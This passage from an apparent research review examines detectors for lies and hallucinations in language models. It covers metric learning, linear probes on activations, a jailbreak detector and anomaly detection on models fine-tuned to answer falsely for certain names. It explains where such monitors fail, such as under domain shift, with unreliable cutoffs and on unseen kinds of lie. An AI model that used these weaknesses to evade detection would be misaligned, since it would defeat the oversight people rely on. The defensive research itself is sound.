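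### Linear classifiers on frozen features

The few-shot results changed in a similar way once researchers improved the baseline. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary classifier on the known classes, froze its features and fitted a new linear layer to the support set. They also trained on distorted copies of the images, which earlier versions of this baseline had left out. This raised its five-example accuracy on miniImageNet from 54.5% to 62.5%, close to the 64.2% of prototypical networks under the same conditions.

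Comparing by similarity still helped when the network was small. On unseen bird species with five examples, the linear baseline scored 64.2%, prototypical networks scored 76.4%, and a cosine classifier scored 79.3%. The cosine classifier compared an image's features with a learned vector for each class, and it was trained like an ordinary classifier rather than in episodes. When Chen and colleagues used deeper networks, the differences between methods on birds shrank sharply.

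These comparisons change the embedding and the decision rule together. In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) varied only the decision rule. They trained one embedding through ordinary classification, froze it, and applied both nearest neighbours and logistic regression to it. The test classes were all absent from training, and in tieredImageNet and FC100 they also came from different broad categories than the training classes.

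| Dataset | Nearest neighbour, 1 example | Logistic regression, 1 example | Nearest neighbour, 5 examples | Logistic regression, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 56.3% | 58.7% | 70.0% | 78.3% |
| tieredImageNet | 64.8% | 67.6% | 78.8% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-FS | 64.4% | 66.9% | 78.0% | 84.8% |
| FC100 | 38.4% | 40.4% | 49.1% | 57.2% |

The small advantage with one example came from differences in feature vector length. After Tian and colleagues rescaled every vector to length 1, nearest neighbours and logistic regression performed similarly. With five examples, logistic regression remained clearly better. Nearest neighbours relies on the single closest example, whereas logistic regression can use all five to weight the features. The experiment doesn't show that logistic regression would beat a prototype, which also uses all five.

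This comparison is the most relevant to deception detectors, because they usually read the activations of a model that isn't retrained. Tian and colleagues also tested embeddings trained without class labels, which are more like a language model's activations. With five examples per class, the best of these scored 73.9%, against 73.8% for an embedding of the same kind trained with labels. The quality of the representation apparently mattered more than whether its training had included classification.

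Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, later found that the method for training an embedding can be chosen independently of the method for adapting it to new classes. Researchers can therefore pair a metric-trained embedding with a linear classifier, or compute prototypes from an embedding that had no metric training.

### Different metric losses, similar results

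Few-shot tests don't show whether a better metric loss would help. Papers on new losses often reported improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, a 2006 method that pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found that researchers had often changed the network as well as the loss, or had chosen their settings by looking at the test results.

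They gave every loss the same network and tuned its settings on separate classes. They then measured how often an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class, using classes absent from training:

| Method | Birds | Cars | Online products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained features, no further training | 51.1% | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| Contrastive loss (2006) | 68.1% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Triplet loss (2006) | 64.2% | 79.1% | 72.7% |
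| Normalised softmax, a classification loss | 65.7% | 83.2% | 75.7% |
| ArcFace, a classification loss (2019) | 67.5% | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Training on related classes helped a lot, so learning an embedding is justified. The choice of loss made much less difference. Normalised softmax, which is close to ordinary classification, beat the triplet loss on unseen classes in all three datasets.

### When the new images come from elsewhere

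In most of these tests, the new classes come from the same dataset as the old ones. A deception detector may face a larger change, such as from short factual answers to long reports by an agent. Chen and colleagues tested a larger change between image datasets by training on miniImageNet's general objects and testing on bird species, with a deeper network and five examples per class. The linear baseline was the most accurate, at 65.6%. Prototypical networks and the cosine version of the baseline both scored 62.0%, and matching networks, which compare an image with each support example, scored 53.1%.

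The decision rule was part of the problem. Accuracy improved significantly when Chen and colleagues kept the matching network's features but fitted a new linear classifier to the support examples. The features evidently contained useful information about birds that the similarity rule didn't use.

Other tests gave similar results. *LibFewShot* (2021), which presents a software library for comparing few-shot methods, found that ordinary pretraining usually did somewhat better than metric-based methods across six changes of dataset, especially for the large change from miniImageNet to cars. All methods lost a lot of accuracy. Tian and colleagues trained an embedding on ImageNet and tested it on ten datasets, including drawings, fungi and traffic signs. Logistic regression on that embedding averaged 68.0% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for the best of seven earlier methods on each dataset, and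 did worse only on aircraft.

Medical images are even further from ordinary photographs. *FHIST* (2022), a benchmark of microscope images of tissue, describes an earlier benchmark by Guo and colleagues that covers radiology, skin disease and satellite images. *FHIST* also cites a method for adapting ImageNet features to distant domains, which was promising on non-medical images but improved results little on chest X-rays.

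To see how performance changes as the new classes get less familiar, Milbich, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning*, built a series of tests of increasing difficulty. They measured the gap between training and test images with the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of their features:

$$d = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

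They then moved whole classes between the training and test sets to widen the gap. The usual test on cars turned out to be very easy, with a distance of 8.6 between the two sets. The distance was 2.3 for a random split, where both sets contained the same classes, and 123 for the hardest test they built.

Accuracy fell steadily as the distance between training and test classes grew, for every metric-learning method and dataset. On birds, an image's nearest neighbour was the same species about 76% to 79% of the time for most methods on the easiest test, and 58% to 63% on the hardest. Larger networks were slightly more accurate but lost accuracy at a similar rate. When Milbich and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, such as birds and then cars, metric learning rarely improved on the pretrained features it started from.

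Milbich and colleagues retrained the last layer of the embedding on two or five labelled images of each new class, which improved accuracy most on the hardest tests. They also tried large pretrained models with no further training. One of them, BiT, beat the best metric-learning methods on birds but was well behind them on cars and products. CLIP came close to those methods on cars only when the shift between training and test classes was large. So good general features can make metric learning unnecessary in one domain but be inadequate in another.

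### Squeezing a class into a point

Metric learning can also remove information needed to recognize a new class, as Levi and colleagues showed with odd and even digits. Supervised contrastive learning carries the same risk, because it pulls each example towards all the others with the same label and pushes it away from the rest. In the extreme, this causes class collapse, where every example of a class has the same embedding.

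The evidence from larger image tests is less direct. Chen and colleagues tested a cosine classifier, which reduces variation within each class, on unseen birds. It did better than the linear baseline after training on other birds but worse after training on general objects. They suggest that the lower variation may have made the features harder to adapt. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* that representing a class by one or a few prototypes can filter out features that would distinguish unknown classes.

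Their alternative gives each class its own autoencoder, a small network that compresses a feature vector and tries to reconstruct it. The method uses reconstruction error instead of distance to a prototype, so it can represent a class as a curved surface rather than a point. On open-set tests, they report an average improvement of 8.3% in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The method also classified known classes better, which may explain some of the gain.

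However, tight clusters aren't always harmful. Milbich and colleagues found that neither the spread within classes, the distance between them, nor the ratio of the two consistently predicted performance across their tests. Training the network to keep more varied features did help. DiVA, which adds learning objectives that don't depend on class labels, beat a standard margin loss by 2.8 percentage points on birds, 4.1 on cars and 0.4 on products, averaged over all levels of difficulty.

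A linear probe on frozen activations can give a useful feature no weight, but the activations still contain that feature, so a later probe can use it. A similarity-based detector allows this only if it stores the original activations of its support examples as well as their embeddings.

### Setting a cutoff for classes nobody has seen

AUROC hides a further difficulty with distance-based detectors. Suppose a detector flags anything whose distance $d$ from the known classes exceeds a cutoff $t$. Labelled data from those classes can fix the false-alarm rate:

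$$P(d > t \mid \text{known}) = 0.01$$

But they provide no estimate of $P(d > t \mid \text{new})$, the share of new examples that the detector will catch, because that depends on where the new class lies. If the known classes look different after deployment, the false-alarm rate will change too.

Miller and colleagues' results show that a detector can have an acceptable AUROC and still miss most errors. Their figures imply that when the cutoff was set to keep 95% of CLIP's correct answers, about 69% of its errors on unknown classes also passed. This was with softmax scores, which depend on how similar the image is to one class name compared with the others. With raw cosine similarity to the closest name, about 80% passed. Similarity to the closest name was therefore less informative than a comparison across names, and this held for all five classifiers on which they tried both scores.

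Systems that verify whether two photos show the same person or car have a similar problem, because they apply one cutoff to people and cars absent from training. The training margin isn't a reliable cutoff. In *How Far is Too Far?*, Viotto, Samonek and colleagues (2026) trained networks with a triplet margin of 1 and then used 1 as the cutoff. Average accuracy was 93% when all embeddings had length 1, but 50%, no better than guessing, without that restriction.

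Viotto and colleagues propose setting the cutoff without labels. They plot the distances between many pairs of new images, expecting one peak for matching pairs and another for non-matching pairs, and put the cutoff in the valley between them. On cars in an unfamiliar car park, a cutoff set this way from validation data gave 92% accuracy. Updating the cutoff with unlabelled test images lowered its average from 1.04 to 0.73 and raised accuracy to 97%. The ordinary practice of setting the cutoff with labelled validation data gave 96%, so the benefit was small.

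This method would be risky for detecting deception. It works best when matching and non-matching pairs are fairly balanced, though Viotto and colleagues also tried it on unbalanced data. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, the lies may not form a visible peak. If two peaks appear, they could just as easily separate programming tasks from conversation as lies from honest answers.

### How far the analogy with deception goes

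Open-set recognition detects whether an example belongs to a new class, and few-shot learning identifies which new class it belongs to. A deception detector instead has to detect a property seen in training, deception, in a new kind of answer. Suppose a network learns to label handwritten 1s, 3s and 5s as odd and 2s, 4s and 6s as even. An open-set method could flag a 9 as new, and a good embedding could group all the 9s together, but neither would show that 9 is odd, because odd digits have no shape in common.

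Lies may be easier to detect than odd numbers, because a model may have the same internal feature each time it asserts something it represents as false. Whether it does has to be tested on language models, since experiments on bird species can't show this. A closer parallel is domain generalisation, where the labels stay the same but the kind of data changes, as when a classifier trained on photographs of animals has to recognise the same animals in drawings.

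Musgrave and colleagues and Milbich and colleagues ran what researchers call "zero-shot" tests of metric learning, using no labels from the new classes in training. However, they scored an embedding by matching each new image to other images from those classes. A lie detector that worked this way would need already identified lies of the new type for comparison. These results therefore support few-shot adaptation much more than zero-shot transfer.

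Image datasets also have more classes than deception datasets. The online-products dataset has 11,318 training classes and miniImageNet has 64, while even the detailed list of deception types used by Natarajan and colleagues has 16. Snell and colleagues found that prototypical networks did better on miniImageNet when each training episode contained 20 classes instead of 5, perhaps because the network had to make finer distinctions. A deception dataset with six types can't provide 20-class episodes, and one labelled only as honest or deceptive has the same two classes in every episode.

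It is also hard to learn what makes a class new from only a few classes. Vaze and colleagues criticise tests for this reason when they train on four classes, such as aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks, and treat bees and babies as unknown. A classifier may reject the bee because of simple differences in the image, without having learned anything about object categories. They prefer datasets of only birds, only cars or only aircraft, in which all the classes vary in the same respect. Types of lie can differ in form, motive, subject and format at once, so a detector trained on a few of them could easily respond to the wrong difference.

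For the same reason, the link between accuracy on known classes and performance on unknown ones shouldn't be assumed to hold for lie detectors. In image recognition, performance on unknown classes means flagging an image as unfamiliar, which a classifier can do by giving low confidence. A lie detector that gives low confidence on a new type of lie has not identified it as a lie. The detectors in the preference-learning study by Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, did well on mostly instructed lies but missed most of the uninstructed ones.

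## Detectors trained with triplet and prototype losses on language model states

LLM Factoscope and the Truthfulness Separator Vector apply similarity methods like those used in image recognition to the internal states of language models. Both are designed to detect false answers, whether or not the model represents them as false, so they target ordinary mistakes as much as lies. Both outperformed the alternatives in most of their designers' tests, but those tests don't show that comparing examples caused the improvement. Later work suggests that a carefully fitted linear probe does at least as well on familiar data, but the evidence on unfamiliar data is more limited and more mixed.

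### Factoscope and new factual relations

In *LLM Factoscope* (2023, revised 2024), He, Gong and colleagues trained a detector to identify whether a model has completed a factual statement correctly. Each statement expresses a relation, such as the one between a book and its author.

A language model normally uses only its last layer to predict the next token. Researchers can apply the same prediction step to earlier layers and see what the model would have written if it had stopped there. Factoscope uses this to collect four kinds of internal state across the model's layers:

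- the activations themselves
- the rank each layer gives to the token that the model finally writes
- the tokens that each layer ranks highest
- the probabilities of those top tokens

Factoscope can use the history of an answer's rank across layers as well as the activations. Suppose a model completes "The author of *Emma* is" with "Austen". That token might rank 5,000th after an early layer, 40th after a middle layer and first after a late one. Another answer might rank first only at the very end, after several other names have done so.

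Factoscope processes each kind of state with a separate sub-network and combines the outputs into one embedding. It trains the embedding with a triplet loss, using "correct" and "incorrect" as the labels. To classify a new answer, it finds the closest of 100 labelled examples in its support set and copies that example's label.

On relations that also appeared in training, Factoscope was 96.1% to 98.3% accurate. A harder test left one relation out of training and then tested on it. On Llama2-7B, Factoscope averaged 0.884 over the omitted relations, while two baseline detectors averaged 0.780 and 0.721. On StableLM, it averaged 0.673, above one baseline (0.566) but below the other (0.712).

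StableLM's poor result may be due to a lack of data. Its detector had 3,445 training examples, while Llama2-7B's had 57,614. But a detector for unfamiliar lies may well have to learn from a few thousand examples or fewer, so the StableLM result is arguably more relevant here. Each result also comes from a single training run, so it is hard to know how much of any difference is due to chance.

The Llama2-7B result is still encouraging because the model's states evidently differ between correct and incorrect answers across several relations. But it doesn't show that the triplet loss was responsible, since both baselines read a single layer while Factoscope reads four kinds of state from many layers. To isolate the effect of the triplet loss, a researcher would have to give an ordinary classifier the same four inputs and see whether it did worse.

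It is also unclear whether this was zero-shot transfer, because He and colleagues don't specify whether the support set included the omitted relation. If the omitted relation was book authors, for example, and the support set held some labelled answers about authors, Factoscope could match new answers to those, which would be few-shot adaptation. If the support set held only other relations, the result is zero-shot transfer to a new relation.

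A new relation is a much smaller change from the training data than a new kind of lie. A model that names the wrong author usually hasn't learned the right one. Three of Factoscope's four inputs describe how early and how firmly the model settles on its answer, which could be a good sign of this ignorance. But a model that has learned the right author and deliberately names someone else may settle on the false name just as firmly. Factoscope's training labels don't teach it to distinguish these two cases or to flag an answer that is true but misleading.

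### One trained vector and two prototypes

Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, took a different approach to the embedding. Instead of training a new network to process the activations, they use the language model's own later layers. Their Truthfulness Separator Vector, or TSV, is a single vector $v$ that they add to the activation $h$ of every token at an early or middle layer:

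$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$$

For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the vector has about 4,000 numbers. The strength $\lambda$ is 5 in the main experiments. The model's remaining layers process the altered activations as usual, and the detector reads the last token at the final layer. This happens after the model has finished its answer, so the answer doesn't change. The model's weights don't change either.

Adding the same vector to every answer's activations can help separate true answers from false ones because the later layers are non-linear, so the same vector can affect different answers differently. Training adjusts the vector to make the later layers spread true and false answers apart. The addition wouldn't help a detector that read the activations immediately afterwards, because moving every activation by the same amount leaves the differences between them unchanged.

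The detector rescales the final activation to length 1, giving $r$, and compares it with a prototype for truthful answers, $\mu_T$, and one for hallucinated answers, $\mu_F$:

$$p(\text{truthful}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\kappa(\mu_T-\mu_F)^\top r\big)}$$

Here $\kappa$, for which TSV uses 10, controls how sharply the probability changes. If $r$ has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the truthful prototype and 0.1 with the other, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. With two prototypes, the formula is that of a logistic-regression classifier with the direction $\mu_T-\mu_F$, so TSV's decision rule is linear in $r$ and any advantage must come from the embedding.

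In the first of two training stages, Park and colleagues use 32 labelled answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, or 64 from each of three other question-answering datasets. They adjust $v$ to bring each answer's embedding closer to the prototype for its label, and update the prototypes as a moving average of the embeddings.

The second stage adds unlabelled answers. An algorithm gives each a provisional label, assuming the same proportion of truthful answers as in the labelled set. The 128 answers with the most confident labels join the training data, and the first stage repeats. For TruthfulQA, 95.3% of these provisional labels were correct.

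The table gives AUROCs on LLaMA-3.1-8B. SAPLMA is an earlier detector that feeds activations to a small neural network, and here it was trained on fully labeled data.

| Dataset | TSV, 32 or 64 labels | TSV, all labels | SAPLMA, all labels | Prototypes without the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.782 | 0.520 |
| TriviaQA | 0.840 | 0.872 | 0.837 | 0.502 |
| SciQ | 0.858 | 0.886 | 0.773 | 0.571 |
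| NQ Open | 0.761 | 0.780 | 0.628 | 0.521 |

TSV did well with few labels, but the total was higher than 32 or 64 because Park and colleagues also used 100 question-and-answer pairs from each dataset for validation, including to choose the layer where they add the vector. TSV didn't always beat SAPLMA, which scored 0.820 on TriviaQA with Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with TSV's 0.798. The scores also depend on how answers are labeled. The main results count an answer as truthful if an automatic measure rates it similar enough to a reference answer. When GPT-4o labeled the answers instead, TSV's score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.842 to 0.751, still above SAPLMA's 0.707.

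In the last column of the table, prototypes appear useless without the trained vector, but this result does not support a general conclusion about prototypes.

The prototypes start as random vectors, and each update keeps 99% of the old prototype and adds 1% of the new average. The labelled answers fit into one training batch, so the first stage makes only 20 updates. If the random vectors start at length 1, their contribution to the prototypes still outweighs that of the data by more than four to one at the end of that stage. Nearly random prototypes would give nearly random scores, however well the activations separated true from false. This matters less with the vector switched on, because training can then move the answers towards the prototypes, wherever they are.

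The method can work with very few trained parameters. Park and colleagues also tried LoRA, a standard fine-tuning technique, within the same training procedure. LoRA adjusted 3.4 million parameters and scored 0.836 on TruthfulQA and 0.820 on TriviaQA, slightly below the single vector.

### How far a penalised linear probe gets

Park and colleagues compared TSV with eleven other methods, none of which was a linear probe trained on labelled answers. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) provides much better evidence about how well such a probe can do. Lee and colleagues gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters factual and hallucinated responses from TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial, and trained detectors on the last token's activation. The responses were off-policy, since they came from the datasets and not from the models.

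The main finding is that a linear probe falls to chance level after one direction is removed from the activations. That direction is the difference between the average activations of hallucinated and factual responses. Without it, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.499 across the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
| Linear discriminant analysis with a shrunken covariance | 0.920 |
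| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| Neural network with 256 hidden units | 0.952 |

The first two rows can be read as results for similarity-based detectors, although Lee and colleagues don't describe them that way. A nearest-prototype detector using ordinary distance would also score 0.834 on these activations, and one using Mahalanobis distance with the same shrunken covariance (an estimate pulled towards a simpler one) would score 0.920. Switching to Mahalanobis distance therefore closes about 73% of the gap between plain prototypes and penalised logistic regression.

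The last row matters for metric learning because a non-linear embedding can only help if true and false answers differ in a way that a linear boundary can't capture. The neural network could have captured such a difference, but its AUROC was within 0.002 of logistic regression's in all nine cases. This suggests that a more elaborate embedding would have added very little on data like the training data.

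Lee and colleagues also report that penalised logistic regression matched or beat twelve alternative designs. This is limited evidence about similarity-based detectors, because none of the twelve classifies by nearest prototype or uses a triplet loss. They include detectors that track how the size of the activation changes from layer to layer, join activations from several layers, or project activations onto the model's vocabulary. Eleven of the twelve scored between 0.680 and 0.890 on familiar data, and the other, designed to align two datasets, has no score on such data.

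CLAP, one of two more relevant methods outside that group, is a small transformer that reads all the layers and trains with a contrastive loss that pulls together examples with the same label. It averaged 0.928. Logistic regression did better, scoring 0.952 with the best layer for each model and dataset and 0.941 with the middle layer. CLAP makes its final decision with a trained classifier, so the comparison tests contrastive training rather than classification by distance.

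The other is TSV, which averaged only 0.710. The comparison is hardly fair, because TSV learns from a few labels and a pool of the model's unlabelled answers, while logistic regression had labels for thousands of responses. Lee and colleagues also had to adapt TSV's provisional labelling for two of the datasets, and they note that they tested it outside the setting it was designed for. On TruthfulQA, where they didn't adapt the labelling, TSV scored 0.812.

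SAPLMA, the fully labelled baseline in the TSV experiments, averaged 0.919 here, so penalised logistic regression beat it comfortably. Beating SAPLMA therefore doesn't show that TSV would beat a good linear probe. Nobody has yet tested TSV and such a probe on the same answers with the same few labels.

The difference of means did better than logistic regression in one respect, steering a model's answers. Lee and colleagues pushed one model's activations along each direction while it answered TruthfulQA questions. Pushing away from the hallucinated average made the model choose the true answer more often, and pushing towards it had the opposite effect. The direction from logistic regression had a weaker and less regular effect. Marks and Tegmark found the same pattern in LLaMA-2-13B. The best direction for detecting errors in familiar data may include clues that hardly affect the model's answers,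 and those clues could be the first to fail on new data. This is a guess, since Lee and colleagues' experiment used one model and one dataset.

### New datasets and a handful of labels

In their main tests, Lee and colleagues trained and tested on different parts of the same dataset. When they compared different datasets, the differences of means were nearly at right angles to each other, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.12. The similarity was 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories. So each dataset has a strong direction that separates true from false, but that direction is mostly different from one dataset to the next.

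They suggest that the datasets contain different types of hallucination, each with its own direction. The directions could instead reflect each dataset's formatting and style. The comparison within TruthfulQA is meant to rule this out, but it doesn't really do so, because the two halves share formatting and style as well as type of error. Both explanations therefore predict that the halves agree. To tell them apart, researchers would need different types of error in one format, or one type of error in several formats.

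In a smaller experiment, Lee and colleagues kept the questions the same but changed the source of the answers. They took the difference-of-means direction from TruthfulQA's ready-made answers and used it to score 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written itself. A probe had reached 0.943 on the ready-made answers, but the transferred direction scored 0.477 on the model's own answers, slightly worse than guessing. Many deception probes also learn from text that the model didn't write, so they may fail in the same way, although this result covers only one model and the simplest kind of probe.

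With 500 labelled examples from the target dataset, probes on Mistral-7B averaged 0.703 over the six possible transfers, ranging from 0.641 to 0.746. Probes trained fully on the target datasets averaged 0.931. Lee and colleagues describe the result with 500 examples as rapid recovery, but it left more than half of the gap between guessing and full training.

TSV transferred better in the case for which Park and colleagues give exact figures. A vector trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.798 zero-shot on TriviaQA, slightly below the 0.840 of one trained on TriviaQA itself. However, the two datasets differ in subject, and perhaps in the reason for the errors, but hardly in task. In both, the model writes a short answer to a factual question under the same prompt, and the detector looks for wrong answers. The test also doesn't include a linear probe, which might have transferred just as well.

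The two studies differ in their models, datasets and who wrote the answers, so their results can't be compared directly and don't show that TSV adapts to new data better than a linear probe does.

TSV did noticeably worse with 8 labelled answers, but with 32 or 64 it came close to its performance with full labelling. For TruthfulQA, full labelling means only about 500 answers, since the dataset has 817 questions and a quarter are reserved for testing. TSV assumes that true and false answers are about as common in the unlabelled pool as in the labelled set. When Park and colleagues reversed the proportions in the labelled set, TSV's AUROC fell from 0.842 to 0.821 on TruthfulQA and from 0.858 to 0.827 on SciQ. The mismatch would be much larger for a detector of rare lies. If half of the labelled answers were lies but only one in a thousand unlabelled answers was, the algorithm would mislabel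 hundreds of honest answers, and the detector would depend on its confidence filter to keep them out of training.

In the mean-shift study, logistic regression did worse than partial least squares with 200 or fewer labels and better with 500 or more. Partial least squares reduces the activations to a few directions before classifying them, and the first direction is the difference of means, so with few labels it helps to stay close to the class averages. This fits the argument for using prototypes in few-shot adaptation, where there may be too little data to learn a separate weight for each of several thousand coordinates. But the labels in this study came from the same dataset as the test examples, and the classifiers weren't also trained on older data.

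### Prototypes and a linear classifier on the same embedding

To find out whether prototypes themselves transfer better, researchers have to test both decision rules on new data using the same embedding. Qiu and Li ran this test in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (November 2026), but on harmful prompts instead of lies. Their detector looks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training.

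The detector passes the text through a separate and much smaller model, an MPNet sentence encoder, which turns each input into one vector. It doesn't read the activations of the model it protects, so it can use only what is in the text. That may be enough to detect a harmful request but not a convincing lie. The study's comparison of decision rules is useful here, but the study doesn't test whether activations reveal deception.

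Qiu and Li first fine-tuned the encoder on pairs of inputs to make the embeddings of inputs from the same class (harmful or benign) more similar and those from different classes less similar. They then grouped each class into 4 to 12 clusters and stored each cluster's centre as a prototype. They scored a new input by its distances to the nearest harmful prototype and the nearest benign one. Because each class has several prototypes, this rule isn't linear. They compared it with logistic regression on the same fine-tuned embeddings.

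On data from the training source, logistic regression was slightly better than the prototypes on three of the four benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.987 against 0.986 on WildGuardMix, 0.991 against 0.990 on WildJailbreak and 0.894 against 0.877 on BeaverTails. It also had 36,000 more labelled examples on each of these three. The fine-tuning improved the prototypes by 9 to 18 percentage points and logistic regression by 4 to 13, so logistic regression depended less on having well-separated clusters.

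To test the detectors on unseen sources, Qiu and Li trained them on one benchmark and evaluated them on the other three, without any adjustment. Each cell below gives the AUROC for prototypes first, then for logistic regression.

| Training source | WildGuardMix | WildJailbreak | BeaverTails | TomGibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | – | 0.980 / 0.981 | 0.744 / 0.741 | 0.831 / 0.841 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.969 / 0.970 | – | 0.635 / 0.595 | 0.778 / 0.769 |
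| BeaverTails | 0.814 / 0.803 | 0.728 / 0.762 | – | 0.723 / 0.689 |
| TomGibbs | 0.714 / 0.690 | 0.654 / 0.666 | 0.666 / 0.660 | – |

The prototypes averaged 0.769 and logistic regression 0.764. The very high scores between WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak aren't good evidence of transfer, because the two datasets share some prompts. Without those two cells, the prototypes lead by about 0.007 on average and are ahead in seven of the other ten. That lead is small and comes from a single random seed. The training source mattered far more than the decision rule, and both methods lost most of their reliability whenever the new source was really different.

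The prototypes lead by slightly more on accuracy, at 71.9% against 70.3%, but the difference is partly due to the cutoffs, which Qiu and Li set on the original source for both methods. On unseen sources, logistic regression flagged 47% of benign inputs and missed 17% of harmful ones, while the prototypes flagged 33% and missed 26%. After training on TomGibbs, the smallest benchmark, logistic regression flagged between 72% and 91% of benign inputs, and the prototypes between 35% and 42%. At these cutoffs, a user who cared most about missed attacks would prefer logistic regression.

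The two methods also learned from different examples. The extra examples for logistic regression on WildJailbreak were mostly plain requests, while the prototypes came only from adversarial ones. Some of the difference in transfer could therefore come from the examples rather than the decision rule.

Qiu and Li also tested whether separating the subtypes helps. They treated the clusters of harmful inputs as provisional subtypes and trained the encoder further to separate them from one another as well as from benign inputs. The harmful clusters became much more distinct, but the boundary between harmful and benign became less clear. After five rounds, the prototypes' AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.961 on WildGuardMix and from 0.877 to 0.833 on BeaverTails, while that of logistic regression fell by only about 0.01 on each. On TomGibbs, the prototypes improved slightly, from 0.959 to 0.964, while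 logistic regression fell from 0.980 to 0.958.

These results fit the expectation that type labels reduce the pressure to learn what all the types have in common. However, the types were clusters found by an algorithm, not categories defined by a person. Qiu and Li also measured the effect only on familiar sources, where separate types help least.

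## Measuring distance from trusted behaviour instead of similarity to lies

Researchers can also train a detector without examples of lies, which makes every type of lie equally new to it. In this form of novelty detection, they record a model's activations while it behaves in ways they trust, fit a statistical description to them, and flag later answers whose activations are far from it. In experiments, distance from trusted behaviour has separated truthful from untruthful answers almost perfectly on some tasks and no better than guessing on others. Harmless changes of language or topic can also increase this distance more than deception does.

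Researchers often call this approach mechanistic anomaly detection. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes the goal as flagging outputs that a model produces by abnormal internal processes, even if the outputs look ordinary. Its tests mainly use backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, because researchers can plant these but can't yet reliably obtain models that deceive of their own accord.

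### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer truthfully when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contains the name Bob. They fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 quirky models. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if it equals the true answer with the first digit raised by one. Given "45 + 32 = 87", the model should answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob. In another task, Bob calls a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words.

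These errors resemble lies because the model still represents the right answer. A probe trained on correct labels could predict the right answer from the final layer about as well in Bob's prompts (AUROC of 0.862) as in Alice's (0.867). But the model may not be lying. Some prompts ask whether Bob *thinks* a city is in the northern hemisphere, so an answer that is wrong about the city may correctly report Bob's belief. The experiments are therefore better evidence about detecting a change in how a model answers than about detecting lies.

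### The 2023 method

People can usually check a model's answers to easy questions but not to very hard ones. Mallen and colleagues therefore built the detector from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of both characters' questions:

1. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict Alice's answers from the activations.
2. They combined the probes' outputs for each question into one vector, with one number per layer.
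3. They fitted a Gaussian to the vectors from Alice's easy questions.
4. They scored each hard question by its Mahalanobis distance from the centre of that Gaussian.

Most versions used correct answers to the easy questions as labels, but none used an example of Bob's behaviour.

The Mahalanobis distance can be large even when no single layer's output is unusual. Suppose the outputs at two layers each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4 on Alice's easy questions, with a correlation of 0.95. A question with outputs (2, 2) has a distance of about 1.0, while one with outputs (2, −2) has a distance of about 6.3, because the two outputs almost never differ that much on the easy questions. Something similar may happen on Bob's prompts, where probes in the middle layers tended to track the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's false one.

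The detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. With logistic regression, it averaged 0.94 and scored above 0.99 on most tasks. It did worst on book authors (0.78), science questions (0.83) and capital cities (0.85), where the models' answers differed less between the two characters.

However, every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed by responding to the name. The AUROC also compares hard questions only with other hard questions. A cutoff set on easy questions might flag most hard ones, including those the model answers truthfully. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a cutoff could be difficult.

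### More names and other measures of distance

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted data used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used twelve others from each group, with different and harder questions. On Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis detector did no better with the extra names on any task except modular addition, and did much worse on many. The original two names had evidently made detection easier. The new names may still have helped, because fine-tuning had taught the model which ones belonged together.

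Johnston and colleagues also compared several ways to measure how unusual an activation is. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the trusted data are around a new point with how crowded they are around its neighbours. If $N_k(x)$ contains the $k$ trusted examples nearest to $x$, and $\rho$ is the local density (roughly, one divided by the average distance to the nearest neighbours), then

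$$\text{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{\rho(o)}{\rho(x)}$$

A factor near 1 is normal. If a new point is 4 units from its nearest trusted examples, and those examples are typically 1 unit from their own neighbours, the point's factor is about 4. This method suits trusted data that form several clusters, because a single Gaussian also covers the empty space between the clusters.

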